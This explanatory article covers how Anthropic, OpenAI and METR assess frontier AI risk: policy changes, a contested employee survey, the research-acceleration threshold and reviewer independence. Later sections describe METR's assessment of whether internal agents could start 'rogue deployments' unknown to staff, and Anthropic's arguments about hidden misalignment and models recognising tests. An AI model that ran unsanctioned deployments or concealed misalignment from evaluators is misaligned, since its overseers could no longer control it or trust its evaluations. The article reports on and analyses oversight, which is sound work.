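Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and they expect much less reaction to a report in which the company rates the risk as too high but defends the release anyway. They also worry that other developers will weaken their policies without becoming more open, and they object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

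On closer reading, they became more positive. The old policy's commitment to pause was always conditional, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its mitigations if competitors did not match them. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that nobody will keep. They also value the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release, and note that Anthropic has not lowered any mitigation already in place.

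In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the policy depends mainly on trust. Version 3 is also harder for outsiders to check. Under the old policy, they could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the required protections were running. Now they have to judge whether the argument in a risk report is sound, which usually requires evidence that only the company holds.

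Yet the February policy required an independent review only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had redacted it significantly. Anthropic decided whether both conditions held. The first condition is very demanding because the model must be able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could also request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

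### OpenAI's separate reports

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, divides risk reporting between two documents. Staff first write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If it has, they write a Safeguards Report on the planned mitigations and the evidence that these sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Models at the High level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and those at the Critical level must also have them during development.

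This arrangement makes it easy to see which question OpenAI has answered. But the second report depends on the first, so if the testers underestimate a model, nobody has to show that its safeguards work. The framework also gives little protection against harms that don't require high ability, such as the refund agent's mistakes.

Anthropic's combined report can cover more, but it is harder to interpret. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability and a 10% chance that its mitigations would fail. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If the next model certainly has the ability, the chance rises to 10%, even though the mitigations are as good as before. A reader who saw only the first model's rating could not tell how little the mitigations had contributed to it.

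OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. Separating the reports therefore doesn't remove the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to change its policy.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. If AI systems could do research by themselves, they might speed up progress in dangerous fields, including AI itself. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate to establish it.

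Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic based the first claim mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would have given the same answers as if they had thought it was 1%, though few people would call a 40% chance very low.

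Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been forecasting a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR counted this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

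METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question and answered too low, the follow-ups would not have caught the mistake.

The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

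The second step would have been in doubt even if the survey had been perfect. If AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still accelerate enormously. Anthropic had also assumed, without giving an argument, that AI research was an early proxy for other sciences. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but was uncertain whether the second step held.

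METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Those months of use came after the release, so they could not have informed Anthropic's decision. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report.

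METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. The extra option would probably help more than the larger sample, because 160 employees who misjudged the model in the same way would be no more accurate than 16. METR also suggested tracking signs of acceleration that do not depend on opinion, such as research spending and algorithmic efficiency.

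### The August report on misalignment

In its August report, which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Misalignment means a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These were far from catastrophic, so they presumably affected the rating by making Anthropic less certain about how its models behave and how well it can contain them.

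Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. Some concern the danger before mitigations, such as the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Two concern whether mitigations would prevent a catastrophe from misalignment. Anthropic considers this "likely" if it knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unknown and affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Another claim is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

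For that last kind of misalignment, the rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that it is "very unlikely" to exist. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that it exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the mitigations would work against it. The chance that it exists and the mitigations would fail is then 0.4%. If the chance that it exists should have been 5%, the result would be 2%. Even a perfectly reliable test of the mitigations would not reveal that error.

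Anthropic has four kinds of evidence that such misalignment is absent: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of the training these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. It judges that each kind alone makes the misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". The combined rating is reasonable if the four are largely independent. They would be less independent if models can recognise when they are being tested, because the earlier models and the new ones could then both have looked better than they were. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

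### A dispute about a factor of two

The rating for automated research stayed low, though the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company as noticeably less sure of it than before. In February, Anthropic set the threshold for this risk at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, and it revised that threshold in its policy before the August report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

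*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public wording with the private version that METR read, which was less definite. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the factor was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

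METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on 11 weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

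| Measure | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

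METR also used a different baseline. It compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the February threshold referred to 2018–2024, so a factor of two in one comparison is not necessarily a factor of two in the other. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's public statement sounded like a finding that it was below the threshold, but the evidence could show only that it was near it. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

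On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The policy allows either basis. The decision resembles the ASL-3 activation, when the company also acted before it had shown that a model was dangerous.

A declaration about future models leaves open whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November study that it apparently had, according to a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Even if Cotra is right, the August statement may have been correct when Anthropic made it, because the study describes the pace of research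 in October, not in July.

The episode also tests Anthropic's argument about incentives. According to Williams and Freund, crossing this threshold under the February policy committed the company only to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap. Under the old policy, a comparable crossing would have required a full case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. If burdensome requirements had been the only reason to avoid declaring a crossing, Anthropic should have been as frank in public as in private in its August report. It was not, although it did declare the crossing three months later. The declaration settles only whether this risk needs attention, because measuring the pace of research can't show whether any mitigation for the risk works.

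### From testing models to assessing companies

METR used to be best known for evaluating individual models. In January 2025 it argued that testing a model before its public release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because the model could already be dangerous inside the company. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For this review, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR still evaluates individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but much of its work now concerns how companies use their models and what they claim about them.

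METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, goes beyond reviewing companies' arguments and makes its own assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company over four weeks, without waiting for a product release, and designed the exercise to be repeatable.

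METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own although no person knows about it or has allowed it. It arranged the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents could take.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt such actions.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

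A rogue deployment requires means, motive and opportunity, so the three work as a short risk model. Stronger security could reduce the risk even if the agents stayed just as capable and as inclined to misbehave. Evidence about means and motive helps to show whether a company needs mitigations, and evidence about opportunity shows whether the existing ones are good enough.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. This does not mean any agent had started one. The reassuring part of the conclusion depends on the agents' limited abilities, and METR expected it to weaken substantially within months as the agents improved. By December 2026 the evidence was about nine months old. METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

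The results are of little use for choosing between providers, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. A law firm that wanted to know which of the four had the best safeguards would have to ask each company.

### How independent the reviewers are

METR depends on companies for access, and its agreements with them have varied widely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The table compares it with METR's other recent assessments.

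| Assessment | What METR could use | The companies' power over publication | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February report on automated research | The report, private supplements and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information from four companies | Silent exit and redaction of their own information | Some supporting details |
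| August report on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The number of redactions is a poor guide to how independent a review was. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but the reviewers had seen much less than METR's staff saw for the study of research speed. A company with a veto may also never need to use it, if reviewers know about it and word their reviews to avoid it. Neither of the reviews subject to a veto shows obvious signs of this, and the May one was sharply critical.

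In the Frontier Risk Report, the companies could not veto publication, but any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. A company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw, so the published findings could be better than the true average.

METR acknowledges the other compromises. Its need for good working relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each choice may have been reasonable, but only METR knows how many it made.

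The redactions in the study of research speed were more serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a real safety concern, since a description of how one company doubled its pace might help others do the same. But a company would also want to hide that information from competitors for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

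METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then examine the evidence without Anthropic having to reveal it to competitors.

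In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

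Under this arrangement Anthropic cannot veto publication. According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), the company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. These terms are clearly better than a general right to redact, but they may still leave important gaps, because some of the best evidence about how fast a company is progressing could fall into a protected category.

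METR has also limited its financial dependence on AI companies. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for this work and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models for the study of research speed, and Bot Mutiny says METR used them mostly to analyse data.

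Critics of the arrangement see a possible conflict of interest, point to past problems in the auditing industry, and want stronger government regulation. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison describes the evaluators' access better than their authority. Bank examiners work for a public regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't make them leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR could publish a warning if it found an unacceptable risk, but it could not order the company to stop.

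Reviewers also need more than access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. For example, an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic correctly counted every answer in the survey of 16 employees, and still not have known whether the employees thought the chance was 1% or 45%.
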